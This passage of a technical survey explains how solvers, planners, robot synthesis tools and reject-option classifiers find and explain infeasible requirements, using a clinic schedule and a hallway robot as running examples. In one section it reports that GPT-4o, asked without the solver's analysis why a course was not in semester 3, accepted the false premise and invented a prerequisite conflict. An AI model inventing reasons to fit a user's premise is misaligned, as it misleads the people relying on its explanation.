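| x + y ≤ 10 | Yes, with x = 6 and y = 5 | Puts it back |
| x ≤ 8 | No | Leaves it out |

The filter needs only one pass because, after putting a constraint back, it only removes others, and removing constraints cannot destroy an existing solution. The number of tests therefore equals the number of constraints. Each test needs a definite answer, because if the filter assumed that no solution exists when a test had merely failed to find one, it could discard a constraint that belongs to the conflict. To avoid this error, Fischetti's program stops its search when a test remains undecided.

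The elastic filter gives each constraint a slack variable, which is the amount by which a plan may violate it, and the solver finds the plan with the smallest total slack. For the clinic this total is 1. Suppose all the slack falls on x ≥ 6. The filter then makes that constraint rigid and solves again, and the slack moves to, say, y ≥ 5. Once that is rigid too, the slack moves to x + y ≤ 10. When all three are rigid there is no solution, so the conflict lies among them. The room limit never needed any slack, so the filter leaves it out of this set. On larger problems the set may include constraints that aren't needed for the conflict, and a deletion filter can then remove them.

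A solver can also use slack variables to find repairs. Lowering the first requirement to 5 allows 5 sessions of each kind. Lowering the second to 4 allows 6 and 4, and paying staff for an eleventh session allows 6 and 5. Each change is one session, so size is no reason to prefer one, although a new patient waiting for a first appointment might have a preference. Chen and colleagues note that a solver could weight each slack by the cost of the change. Some weighting is unavoidable when the constraints have different units, because there is no natural way to convert between sessions and milligrams per decilitre.

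### When there is more than one conflict

Now suppose the manager limits new-patient sessions to 5. The constraints x ≥ 6 and x ≤ 5 then form a second IIS, and the first one remains.

A deletion filter reports only one of the two conflicts, depending on the order in which it tests the constraints. If it tests x ≤ 5 first, the other constraints still conflict, so it discards x ≤ 5 and ends with the original three. If it tests x ≤ 5 last, it ends with x ≥ 6 and x ≤ 5. A clinic that receives the first report might pay for an eleventh session and find that the solver still finds no solution. The report was correct, but it fails the test that fixing the stated problem should change the outcome.

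The number of IISs can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, so listing every conflict is not a general remedy (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2025, *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*). Checking a repair by solving the problem again before suggesting it is more practical. Minimizing the total slack includes this check, because the solution has to resolve all the conflicts at once. Here it would relax x ≥ 6 to x ≥ 5, which removes both conflicts with a total slack of 1. Any repair that keeps x ≥ 6 needs a total slack of at least 2.

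### A conflict or an impossible requirement

If an IIS has only one member, that constraint is infeasible on its own. If it has more, the constraints conflict with each other. The number of members depends on what the solver treats as a constraint. If the manager chose the limit of 5, then x ≥ 6 and x ≤ 5 are conflicting preferences, and the clinic can give up either. If the building has space for only 5 sessions, the limit is a fact about the available plans, and x ≥ 6 is impossible on its own.

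A solver can't distinguish facts from requirements using the inequalities alone, so the operator has to mark the facts. The filter can then keep them in place and test only the requirements. SCIP has a similar setting that keeps the limits on individual variables and removes only other constraints. With the staff total marked as a fact, the original conflict shrinks from three constraints to two requirements, 6 new-patient sessions and 5 follow-ups, which is probably how a manager would describe it.

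### Which constraint is wrong

An IIS shows that at least one of its constraints must change, but it doesn't identify the mistake. Someone may have typed 10 for the staff total instead of 12, or the referral figures may be out of date. *OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) describes the same difficulty in supply chains. When a stock equation conflicts with a capacity limit, the analyst still has to find out whether someone understated capacity, overstated demand or entered the wrong delivery time. Worse, a wrong time index can produce a misleading IIS.

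Ao and colleagues tested how well language models handle this. A program put a known error, such as a capacity far below demand, into each of 976 working supply-chain models. The language models could request an IIS, change constraints and solve again, for up to 20 steps. On average, 22 commercial language models made 27.6% of the broken problems solvable. Two small models that the researchers trained for the task did so for 97.2%. The strongest commercial models tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the 27.6% figure is probably out of date.

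About one in four of the repairs that worked mathematically violated basic supply-chain theory. For instance, a repair can loosen a capacity limit until a warehouse orders ten times what it can handle. The solver then returns a solution, but the model no longer describes the warehouse. To catch such cases, the researchers had to write five checks for whether a plan is sensible.

*ORPilot* (2026) turns written requests into optimization models. When a model is infeasible, the tool may have mistranslated a feasible request, or the request may be contradictory. It currently responds to both by asking the language model to revise the optimization model and try again. This works for a mistranslation, but a revision can make a contradictory request solvable only by changing what the user asked for. The paper proposes a classifier to separate the two cases, followed by an IIS in plain language if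 the request is contradictory.

### Why a short conflict is hard to find

People can check a conflict between three constraints at a glance, but few would read one with fifty. "Irreducible" does not mean short. It means only that no member is superfluous, and the same problem can have a short IIS and a very long one. In one of Fischetti's test problems the smallest has 30 elements, while a standard solver followed by a deletion filter typically returned one with 52. (An element here is a constraint, a limit on a variable or a whole-number requirement.)

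Finding the smallest IIS is NP-hard even for linear constraints, so no known method is fast on every large problem. A method must find a small IIS and also show that no smaller one exists. Fischetti shows this with plans that satisfy almost all the constraints. In the original clinic problem, the plan x = 5, y = 5 breaks only x ≥ 6. This plan satisfies any set of constraints that leaves out x ≥ 6, so every conflict must include x ≥ 6. In the same way, the plan x = 6, y = 4 shows that every conflict includes y ≥ 5, and the plan x = 6, y = 5 shows that every conflict includes x + y ≤ 10. Every conflict therefore has at least three constraints, so the three-constraint conflict that the filter found is the smallest possible.

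With the manager's limit of 5 added, the plan x = 5, y = 5 still breaks only x ≥ 6, so every conflict must include x ≥ 6. The plan x = 6, y = 4 now breaks both y ≥ 5 and x ≤ 5, so every conflict must also include at least one of those two. The smallest possible conflict therefore has two constraints, such as x ≥ 6 and x ≤ 5. On large problems, the program collects many of these plans and looks for the smallest set of constraints that includes at least one broken by each plan.

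Fischetti tried this on 30 problems from a public competition, with up to 1,000 elements each and 20 minutes of searching. On about half of them, the lower bound reached the size of the smallest conflict found. On the others, the gap between the two could be wide. For one problem, the filter returned a conflict with 211 elements, and the best lower bound was 22.

Whether finding the smallest IIS is worth the extra computation depends on the problem. Fischetti reports that in Lera-Leri and colleagues' auction and scheduling problems, the smallest IIS was more than two constraints shorter than the solver's in only 7% of cases, and it took about 10,000 times as long to compute. For an operator waiting for an explanation, the ordinary filter is usually the sensible first choice.

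### Putting a conflict into words

An IIS is a list of formulas, and many people who need it can't read them. Harvey Greenberg built a program for analysing such failures in the 1980s and hoped that users could one day question it in ordinary language. Chen and colleagues attempted this in 2023 with OptiChat, which connects the language model GPT-4 to a solver. The solver computes the IIS, and GPT-4 explains it and suggests which numbers to change. GPT-4's instructions include examples of what is adjustable in practice, such as the size of a storage tank but not the number of hours in a day. Once the user agrees, the solver adds slack only to the numbers the user chose.

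In the trial, 8 inexperienced users worked on 20 broken models and reported a success rate of 88%, while 7 experienced users worked on 38 and reported 96.77%. These self-reported rates may be averages of personal estimates, since 88% of 20 is not a whole number. The trial had no comparison group of beginners working without the chatbot. It also counted a repair as a success if the model ran again, and the supply-chain results show that such a repair can be far from a good one.

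For about three-quarters of the models, the experienced users surveyed needed 15 to 30 minutes just to understand what the model was about. The repair took less than 5 minutes in about half the cases. An explanation that describes the constraints in terms of tanks and shifts may therefore save more time than a faster way of finding the IIS.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* that OptiChat offers only the smallest repair and ignores how good the resulting plan is. Their tool, MOID, plans delivery routes by minimizing both distance and rule-breaking. It produces a range of plans, from long routes that almost comply to short ones that break more rules. A language model then writes a program that translates each plan into advice, such as using a larger vehicle or allowing a later delivery time.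 For the clinic, the equivalent would be to show the three repairs side by side with the drawbacks of each.

Li and colleagues compared the tools on 50 types of impossible routing problem. MOID scored far better than OptiChat, but the scoring favors a wide range of trade-offs between distance and rule-breaking, which OptiChat isn't designed to produce. A more direct test used 100 plans for which the researchers had worked out the correct advice. The language models gave the correct advice more often with a simple method that moves each broken limit just far enough to allow the plan than with a more elaborate one. The study had no participants, so it is unknown whether people choose better from several options than from one.

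### Answering "why not?"

People also question solvers that have found a solution. A student whose recommended timetable puts a course in semester 2 may ask why it could not be in semester 4. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, turn this question into a problem about conflicts. They add the student's wish as a constraint, together with a rule that the new timetable must be at least as good as the old one, and run the solver again. There are three possible results:

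- If a solution exists, the student's alternative is just as good, and the student can have it.
- If the IIS includes the rule about quality, the wish is possible but leads to a worse timetable.
- If the IIS does not include that rule, the wish breaks the university's regulations.

In the example, students must take Programming Fundamentals before two spring-only courses, and they need one of those two before a compulsory course that runs only in autumn. If a student takes Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, which is in spring, the spring-only courses can come no earlier than semester 6. The degree ends there, so no autumn semester is left for the compulsory course. The IIS contains the student's wish and eight regulations.

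GPT-4o then wrote the explanation from either a plain list of the regulations or a "graph of reasons" that also showed which regulations share a decision. The researchers compared 65 pairs of explanations in each of two domains and counted how many of the relevant reasons each explanation mentioned. The graph raised the average share of reasons mentioned from 64% to 84% for degree plans and from 69% to 85% for project schedules. With fewer than five reasons, the plain list worked as well as the graph.

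Even 84% is a problem, because removing any one constraint from an IIS allows the rest to be satisfied together. An explanation that omits a reason therefore describes a situation in which the student's wish might have been possible. The texts were also hard to read. By a standard readability formula, the explanations of degree plans require about 21 years of education, but their intended readers are undergraduates. Lera-Leri and colleagues had no human participants and plan a study with students.

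The same paper shows why the solver has to come first. The researchers asked GPT-4o, without giving it the solver's analysis, why the course was not in semester 3. Semester 3 was equally good, but GPT-4o accepted the question's premise and invented a conflict with the prerequisites of later courses. The experiments date from March 2025, and newer models may be less likely to accept a false premise, but the solver's finding of no conflict does not depend on which model writes the text.

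### When the constraints are estimates

The example so far assumes the clinic knows its numbers exactly. A safety-constrained learner usually has only estimates, which can make constraints seem to conflict when they could all be met. Suppose the clinic estimated from a few months of records that it needs 6 and 5 sessions. The true needs might be 5.4 and 4.5, which would fit within 10 sessions.

Much of the work on learned constraints deals with the opposite error, a plan that looks acceptable and isn't. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, explain that a solver tends to choose plans for which a learned constraint is too lenient, because those plans often look best. They therefore require the whole range of likely outcomes, not just the prediction, to satisfy the limit. This is right for certifying a plan, but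 it makes the constraints tighter than the evidence strictly implies. With few records, the added margins alone can leave no solution. An IIS of the tightened constraints would then identify a conflict when the real problem is a lack of data.

To diagnose a conflict, the learner should loosen the constraints by replacing each estimated limit with the most lenient value in its confidence interval, then run the deletion filter. If even the loosened constraints conflict, the true ones must too, provided the intervals contain the true values. With two estimates and a 97.5% confidence interval for each, both intervals contain the true values with probability at least 95%. *Achieving Representative Data via Convex Hull Feasibility Sampling Algorithms* (2022) divides the error in the same way to define when a problem is infeasible with confidence 1 − δ.

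For the clinic, with 10 sessions available, the outcome depends on the lowest and highest totals that the intervals allow:

| New-patient sessions needed | Follow-up sessions needed | Lowest total | Highest total | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 to 6.8 | 4.6 to 5.4 | 9.8 | 12.2 | Insufficient data |
| 5.8 to 6.2 | 4.8 to 5.2 | 10.6 | 11.4 | Conflicting constraints |
| 4.9 to 5.1 | 4.6 to 4.8 | 9.5 | 9.9 | A plan exists |

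The first two rows have the same best estimates, 6 and 5. A filter that used only those estimates would report a conflict in both rows, and in the first row the clinic might give up a requirement it could have kept.

The filter can report any group of conflicting loosened constraints without a further statistical correction, because the 95% confidence level covers all the intervals at once. The true constraints in that group therefore also conflict, at the same confidence. But the group may not be irreducible, because the true constraints are stricter than the loosened ones and a smaller group of them might already conflict.

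*CounterPoint* (Lindsay, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) applies this logic to computer processors. A processor counts internal events, but it can track only a few types at a time, so most counts are estimates. Engineers write down how they believe the chip works, which implies constraints such as "this count can never exceed that one". CounterPoint reports a violation only if the entire confidence region for the counts lies outside what the engineers' description allows. On an Intel chip, it revealed several features that the public documentation barely mentions or leaves out.

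Their work also shows that a joint region for all the counts can confirm violations that separate intervals would miss, using the same data. Many of the counts rise and fall together, and a joint region that takes this into account is smaller. The clinic could benefit in the same way, because only the total matters to the staff. If months with many new patients tend to have fewer follow-ups, the records may give a much more precise estimate of the total than of either part.

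A learned constraint can also be a whole function, such as a model that predicts low blood sugar from the insulin settings. The loosened version must then be lenient enough at every setting at once. The ranges that Ovalle and colleagues use don't ensure this, because each is designed to be right for one new case at a time.

Some conflicts take a long time to prove. In *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback*, Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues (2024) study how a program can use noisy trials to find out whether a set of unknown linear constraints has any solution. They prove that a reliable test needs a number of trials at least proportional to d/Γ², where d is the number of decision variables and Γ measures how far the problem is from the border between solvable and unsolvable. If the clinic's true needs exceeded its capacity by 0.1 sessions instead of 1, the clinic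 could need about a hundred times as many records to prove the conflict. Until it has enough records, "insufficient data" is the accurate reason to give, even though the requirements do conflict.

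## Robots and planners given tasks they cannot carry out

An optimization solver works on a fixed list of constraints, but a robot has to keep making choices while people walk about and doors close, so its task can fail because of events it doesn't control. Some programs can build a robot's controller directly from a written task, or prove that no controller would work. Researchers have tried several ways to explain to the person who wrote the task why none would work.

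### From a written task to a controller

*Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) uses the example of a robot in a hallway that runs from a region called start, on the left, through regions r2 to r8, to the goal on the right. The robot can get across only through r5. The paper states the task in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. In it, □ means "always", ○ means "at the next step", and □◇ means "again and again, without end".

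| Requirement | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Begin at start with the camera on | start ∧ camera | Initial condition |
| When sensing a person, stay out of r5 | □(○person ⇒ ¬○r5) | Safety rule |
| Keep the camera on | □○camera | Safety rule |
| Visit the goal | □◇goal | Goal |

The full specification has the form "assumptions ⇒ requirements". The assumptions describe how the robot's surroundings may behave, and the robot must meet the requirements only if the assumptions hold. The specification for this task includes no assumptions about people, so the sensor may report a person at any time and for any length of time.

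A synthesis program treats the task as a game. At each step the environment sets the sensor to any value the assumptions permit, and the robot then makes a move that obeys the safety rules. The program looks for a controller that meets the requirements whatever the sensor reports. It can work backwards from the goal, collecting the regions from which the robot can be sure of reaching it. Regions r8, r7 and r6 qualify. So does r5, because a robot that senses a person while in r5 can move on to r6. But r4 does not qualify, because the robot can't enter r5 while the sensor reports a person. The collection stops growing before it includes the start, so no controller can guarantee that the robot will complete the task.

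### Unsatisfiable and unrealizable tasks

A task is unsatisfiable if the robot would fail in every environment, as when it is told to start in the kitchen and never be in the kitchen. A task is unrealizable if at least one permitted environment can prevent the robot from completing it. The hallway task is unrealizable but satisfiable, since the robot would succeed if nobody came by.

The hallway requirements are conflicting constraints, because a controller could guarantee the goal or the rule about the person, but not both. An order to visit a room with no door is instead an infeasible specification.

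Failures also look different to an observer. In a deadlock, the robot reaches a situation where every possible move breaks a safety rule. Suppose the hallway robot starts in r5 and has an extra rule to stay put when it senses a person. If a person appears, the extra rule requires it to stay in r5 while another rule requires it to leave. In a livelock, the robot can keep moving safely forever but can't reach one of its goals. The original hallway task causes a livelock, and an observer would see the robot moving back and forth between four regions with no apparent fault.

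### The counterstrategy, and the rules that matter

When no controller exists, the synthesis program can produce a counterstrategy, a plan for the environment that makes the robot fail whatever it does. For the hallway, the counterstrategy is to report a person at every step:

| Robot's position | Sensor reports | Where the robot can go next |
|---|---|---|
| start | Person | start, r2 |
| r2 | Person | start, r2, r3 |
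| r3 | Person | r2, r3, r4 |
| r4 | Person | r3, r4 |

Every move leads to another row of the table, and no row is the goal, which proves that the task is unrealizable. The counterstrategy is a worst case, not a prediction, so an operator might reasonably object that nobody would stand in a hallway forever.

The camera rule plays no part in this failure, but an earlier tool by the same researchers would have highlighted it anyway, because that tool marked all the safety rules together. The newer method runs a deletion filter, which removes safety rules one at a time and checks after each removal whether a controller now exists. The filter keeps the person rule in the explanation because a controller exists without it, and drops the camera rule because removing it still leaves no controller. The result is a minimal core, the equivalent of a solver's IIS. As with an IIS, the order of the checks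 can determine which core the user sees.

Each check can be slow. The bound on its running time grows with the cube of the number of possible combinations of sensor readings, positions and actions, so adding one yes-or-no sensor multiplies the bound by eight. Raman and Kress-Gazit therefore also use an often faster method, in which a logic solver determines whether the robot could reach the goal within a fixed number of steps. If that number is too small, the method gives the building's layout as the reason for failure, because the robot couldn't have arrived in time even with nobody around. This reason is false, since the robot would still be stuck behind r5 if the hallway were shorter. They use 15 steps in most examples, and use repeated checks instead where the faster method is unreliable.

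Raman and Kress-Gazit present two larger test cases set in a house. In one, the robot patrols the rooms. If it senses a person, it must stay with them and radio for help. If it finds a hazardous item, it must carry the item to the porch and drop it there, and it must not be on the porch without an item. It reaches a deadlock if a person appears just as it drops an item, because it must both stay with the person and leave the porch. The earlier tool highlighted every initial condition and safety rule, while the new one highlighted only the few sentences that cause the deadlock.

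The other robot starts on the deck and has to reach the porch. It must avoid the kitchen when it senses a person and the living room when it senses a fire. The two never occur together, so at least one of the rooms is open at any moment, but the environment can still keep the robot from the porch by alternating between the two. The tool again left out the irrelevant rules.

These cases show that the method shortens the explanation, but Raman and Kress-Gazit had no participants, so the cases don't show whether people correct their tasks any faster. They also describe an interactive version for users who find a list of rules hard to follow. The user plays the robot, and the program plays the environment. With the task "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen", the program moves the person the robot is following into the kitchen. When the user tries to follow, the program blocks the move and displays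 the rule about the kitchen.

### Excuses

A planner solves a simpler problem because it treats the starting situation and the effect of every action as known. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If none exists, *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) proposes that the robot offer an excuse, a small change to the starting situation that would make a plan possible. A household robot that can't tidy the kitchen table might report that it could if the kitchen door were unlocked. An excuse is a counterfactual explanation, and it is true by construction because the planner has already found a plan for the changed situation.

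An excuse may change facts about the world or add objects to it, but it may not drop the goal or declare it achieved. It must also be minimal, meaning that it includes no unnecessary changes. Some minimal excuses are more informative than others. Suppose a robot in room 0 has to reach room 1. Door 1 leads to room 1 and door 2 leads to room 2, and both are locked. The key to door 1 is in room 2, and the key to door 2 is in room 1.

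"If door 1 were unlocked" is a minimal excuse. But the robot could unlock door 1 itself if it could get into room 2 and fetch the key, so "if door 2 were unlocked" is a deeper excuse. Göbelbecker and colleagues prefer the deeper excuse and keep searching until they find one that nothing explains further. In this example the search goes in a circle, because the robot could eventually collect the key to door 2 if that door were unlocked, and could unlock the door if it had the key. They accept either excuse in such a circle, and use a cost function to choose between good excuses.

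An excuse is a change to the starting situation that would make the task possible. The planner can find one using extra actions, such as one that sets door 1 to unlocked. It can use these only before its first ordinary action, and each carries a larger penalty than any plan made only of ordinary actions. The plan with the lowest total penalty therefore makes the lowest-penalty changes that allow the task to be done, then carries it out.

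They tested this by deleting facts from standard planning problems until no plan existed. A fast search usually found an excuse within seconds, though it took much longer in one of the three domains. A search for the cheapest excuse often ran out of its 30 minutes. On one delivery problem the fast search took about 1 second and found an excuse with a cost of 5.5, while the thorough search took 29 minutes to find one with a cost of 4.5. (Changing a fact costs 1, and supplying a missing one costs 0.5.)

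Excuses can also show a user that the robot is mistaken about the world. The project grew out of work on a household robot whose sensors often missed things, such as an object on a table. If that robot's excuse is that there is no cup on the table, a user who can see the cup learns that the camera missed it.

### The first step that no plan can reach

An excuse describes what would help, but it may not tell the user why the task was impossible. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, explain this by naming an unreachable subgoal that any plan would have to achieve. In their example, a customer asks for one taxi for four people, but the service insists on two. Any plan with one taxi must at some point have three passengers in the car, and a new city rule allows only two. The service explains that the taxi can't hold three passengers and tells the customer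 about the new rule.

An impossible task has no plans from which to read off the necessary steps, so their method works with simplified versions of the task:

1. Leave out facts, such as the rocks in a rover's path, until the task becomes solvable.
2. In the solvable version, find the subgoals that every plan passes through, and their order.
3. Put back just enough facts to make the task impossible again, and report the first subgoal that the rover can no longer reach.

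Simplifying the task by leaving out facts works because it only removes obstacles. Any plan for the real task would also work in the simplified one, so it would have to pass through the simplified task's subgoals. The omitted facts also serve as a guess at what the user didn't know, and the explanation includes them.

*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (Sarwar and Ray, 2025) extends the idea to systems with continuous quantities such as battery charge. In its example, a rover has 10 units of charge and must collect two samples and then drive to its base. Seven cells of the map lie on every route, and the program reports the sixth, cell 13, as the first that the rover can't reach. The explanation doesn't include the cause, so an operator who sees only "cell 13" may look for a rock there when the rover needs a larger battery.

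Sreedharan and colleagues tested their explanations on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants read a conversation in which Bob proposes a plan for moving a package, Alice asks for an alternative, and Bob has to explain why her alternative is impossible. They then chose the explanation they preferred.

In the first study, 39 of 45 participants passed a control question. About 51% of them chose the unreachable subgoal alone, 44% chose the subgoal with one example of a failed plan, and 5% chose a list of three failed plans. The second study had 60 valid responses out of 75. About 44% chose the subgoal with an example, 31% chose the subgoal alone, and 25% chose the example alone.

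The first result is strong evidence that people dislike lists of failures. The second is weaker than it looks because two of the three options included the subgoal. Random choices would have favoured the subgoal 67% of the time, and with 60 people, the observed 75% could be due to chance. Both studies measured which explanation people liked, not whether they understood the problem or could fix it.

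### Goals to give up

Excuses change the world and keep the goals, but in many tasks only the goals can change, for example because the time available is fixed. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for these cases. Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are at the same time. The program computes the conflict, {dinner, match}, and the corrections, which are the smallest sets of goals whose removal makes the rest possible. Here the parent can give up either dinner or the match. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, translates the user's questions for the program and puts the answers into words.

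Fouilhé and colleagues gave 131 people a harder afternoon-planning problem with 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. Each goal was worth some points, and participants had 15 minutes to find a feasible set with the highest total they could, up to a maximum of 27. Sixty-six participants could chat with the program, and the other 65 chose questions from a fixed menu and received standard answers.

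| | Chat | Menu |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Questions asked per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, although the chat users rated their explanations as significantly more helpful. They asked half as many questions, partly because one chat question, such as "Can I add any other goal?", could trigger several queries. Chat users who asked more questions tended to score higher, but they may have been more motivated. In a sample of 100 questions, the language model interpreted 91 correctly. The researchers did not check whether its summaries of the conflicts were accurate, and a user faced with 224 conflicts has to rely on the summary.

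### Is a proof a poor explanation?

Sreedharan and colleagues object that existing proofs of impossibility are "geared towards automatic verification rather than human understandability". Sarwar and Ray repeat the objection, as does *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026). The objection is plausible, but the user studies above don't test it, because no participant saw a proof.

The hallway is a counterexample. Its four-row table is a complete proof that most people could check in a minute because it is so small. A house with 12 rooms and ten yes-or-no sensors and actions has 12 × 2¹⁰ = 12,288 possible situations, and a table with even a tenth of them would be useless to a reader.

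People also leave out steps that a proof needs. In *Abstraction for Zooming-In to Unsolvability Reasons of Grid-Cell Problems*, Eiter, Saribatur and Schüller (2019) asked ten doctoral students in computer science to mark the part of a grid that showed why a puzzle had no solution. In one puzzle, which required visiting every cell exactly once, most students marked two dead-end cells, since a path can end in one but can't leave it to reach the other. The researchers' program also needed the surrounding cells to establish that there was no solution. In another puzzle, where some cells were cut off, one response gave a repair instead, marking a single obstacle whose removal would solve the problem. The researchers conclude that people disagree about what counts as an explanation.

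A proof may also answer a question that few people ask. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, collected 168 questions from 15 people who had watched plans being carried out. About 90% had the form "why A rather than B?" These plans had succeeded, so the finding may not apply to refusals. If it does, someone whose robot declines will want to know why it can't take one particular route, and a proof that covers every route makes that answer hard to find. Raman and Kress-Gazit's interactive game suits them better, because it responds to the move they had in mind.

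The objection is fair when the proof is long and the reader has to understand it. But the shorter explanations also depend on a proof. "The taxi can't hold three passengers" is convincing only if a program has proved that every plan needs three passengers in the taxi.

### Who needs the proof, the conflict or the repair

For the hallway, the different kinds of explanation would be:

| Explanation | In the hallway | Who can use it |
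|---|---|---|
| Proof | While it senses a person, the robot can reach only four regions, and none is the goal | Someone who must confirm that the task is impossible |
| Conflict | "Visit the goal" and "stay out of r5 when sensing a person" | Whoever wrote the rules |
| Unreachable subgoal | Every route passes through r5 | Someone who expected the robot to get through |
| Excuse | If nobody were around, the robot could cross | Someone in the building |
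| Goal to give up | Visiting the goal | Whoever set the task |

The proof matters most when a wrong answer would be expensive or the program that gave it is unreliable. A company about to build a second hallway should first have the proof of impossibility checked. Another program can do this, so the length of the proof doesn't matter. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), language models were asked to design a circuit that met a specification or write a counterstrategy showing that no circuit could. A separate program checked each result against every possible run and returned any error for correction. With up to two corrections, GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 of 1,586 competition problems, while the best conventional tool solved 1,297. Although the language model can make mistakes, a counterstrategy that passes the check is a sound reason to stop looking for a design.

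Describing the conflict helps people who have the authority to change the requirements. A visitor waiting for the robot can't use that information, but could act on an excuse by stepping out of the hallway.

### When the repair removes a safety rule

The hallway conflict is between a goal and a safety rule, and dropping either one would produce a working controller. The method of repeated checks keeps the goal fixed and removes only safety rules, so a tool that turned those checks into advice would always recommend dropping a safety rule. Raman and Kress-Gazit's tool avoids this by highlighting the conflict and letting the user decide what to change.

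If the operator deletes the person rule, the program returns a controller with a valid proof that it meets the remaining requirements. That proof serves as a safety certificate, but it does not cover the people in the hallway, who had no say in the change. In the house with the hazardous items, deleting the rule about staying with a person would also resolve the deadlock, but the robot could then leave someone who needs help.

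A tool can prevent this by locking the safety rules before it looks for repairs. Fouilhé and colleagues' platform already lets users lock a goal so that every plan has to satisfy it. With the safety rules locked, the remaining repairs would change the building, the robot or the assumptions. *INPROVF* (2025), a paper on repairing robot controllers, describes earlier tools that give the robot new skills or add assumptions about its environment. For example, the hallway robot might learn to ask people to step aside.

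New assumptions need care, because some remove the protection while leaving the rule in place. If the operator adds "the hallway is clear again and again", the robot can wait in r4 until the sensor clears, step into r5 and move on at the next step. If that assumption is wrong, the robot waits forever and nobody gets hurt. If the operator instead adds "there is never a person in the hallway", a controller also exists, but the guarantee no longer holds once a person appears, and the robot may drive into r5 anyway. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in *Realizability Is Not Enough*. In the version of synthesis they use, a robot must obey its safety rules until the environment does something the assumptions forbid, even if something that is assumed to happen eventually never does.

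Even a harmless-looking assumption can produce a useless controller. The robot has to meet its goals only if the assumptions hold, so it can satisfy the specification by making one of them false. If people can't get past the robot while it stands in r2, it could stay there and trap someone in the hallway. That would violate the assumption that the hallway eventually clears, and the robot would have met its specification without ever visiting the goal.

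Conner and colleagues found a related problem in tests that ranged from a coffee maker to a quadcopter. Some of their specifications had valid controllers that could enter a cycle from which the goal was unreachable. Their software now searches each controller for such cycles and does not install one that has them. An operator who has repaired a task should run a similar check, because having a valid controller doesn't guarantee that the robot will do the job.

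## Classifiers that reject an input and explain the rejection

A classifier with a reject option withholds its prediction on some inputs and passes them to a person or a slower test, whereas a synthesis program that finds no controller refuses the whole task. A hospital might let such a classifier diagnose routine cases and send the doubtful ones to a specialist. The specialist will want to know what made a case doubtful, but an explanation can be correct and still leave this out.

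### When to withhold a prediction

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) sets out when a classifier should reject an input. Under Chow's rule, it predicts the most probable class unless the expected cost of an error is greater than the cost of rejecting. Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs a hospital $1,000 on average, and a specialist's review costs $240. If the classifier gives its preferred diagnosis a probability of 70%, the expected cost of an error is 0.3 × $1,000 = $300, so it should reject the case. At 80% the expected cost is $200, so it should give the diagnosis. The threshold is 76%, where the two costs are equal. With only two possible diagnoses, a review that cost more than $500 would never be worthwhile, because the more probable diagnosis is wrong at most half the time.

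*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule gives the best trade-off only if the classifier's probabilities are right. A classifier that reports 80% but is right only 70% of the time will go ahead with cases it should reject, at an average cost of $300 instead of $240. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, so a hospital could set a stricter one for a diagnosis its classifier is overconfident about.

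### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two types of rejection. In an ambiguity rejection, the input lies where the classifier can't reliably tell the classes apart. In a novelty rejection, the input is too different from anything in the training data.

Whether more data would help depends on the kind of uncertainty. Uncertainty is aleatoric if it comes from randomness in the outcomes, which more data can't remove, and epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge. Hendrickx and colleagues illustrate both with a coin that may be unfair. After a few tosses, its chance of landing heads is still unknown. Thousands more would remove nearly all of this epistemic uncertainty, but the next toss would still be unpredictable because its outcome is random.

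More data of the same kind may not resolve ambiguity. If half of the patients with a certain set of test results have the disease, data from another 10,000 such patients will only confirm the 50%. If a hospital requires 76% certainty for these patients, no classifier can meet that requirement from those results, so the requirement is much like an infeasible specification. A new test might separate the sick from the healthy.

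Ambiguity can also arise because the classifier is too simple, for instance if it draws a straight line between classes that a curve would separate. More records won't fix this either, but a more flexible model might. More records are most likely to help when the input is novel, provided they come from similar patients. But an input may also look unfamiliar because a sensor is broken, and then the remedy is to measure again.

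Many classifiers can't detect by themselves that an input is unlike their training data. Logistic regression and support vector classifiers learn how to separate the classes but not where the training data lay. A patient whose test results are far outside the usual range may therefore get an extreme score and a confident diagnosis. To catch such cases, the designer needs to add a separate check, such as measuring the distance to the nearest training examples.

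If an input fails both checks, a program that stops at the first failure will report only the one it ran first, just as a deletion filter's report depends on the order of its tests. It is safer to run both checks and report both results.

### The smallest change that would bring a prediction

Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, explain a rejection with a counterfactual, the nearest input that the classifier would have accepted. For a rejected input x, their program looks for the x′ that minimizes

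|x₁ − x′₁| + |x₂ − x′₂| + … subject to r(x′) ≥ θ

where r measures certainty and θ is the threshold for accepting an input. Minimizing this sum tends to leave many features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Their classifiers store a few typical examples of each class, called prototypes, and assign an input to the class of the nearest one. One measure of certainty, relative similarity, is

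r = (d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

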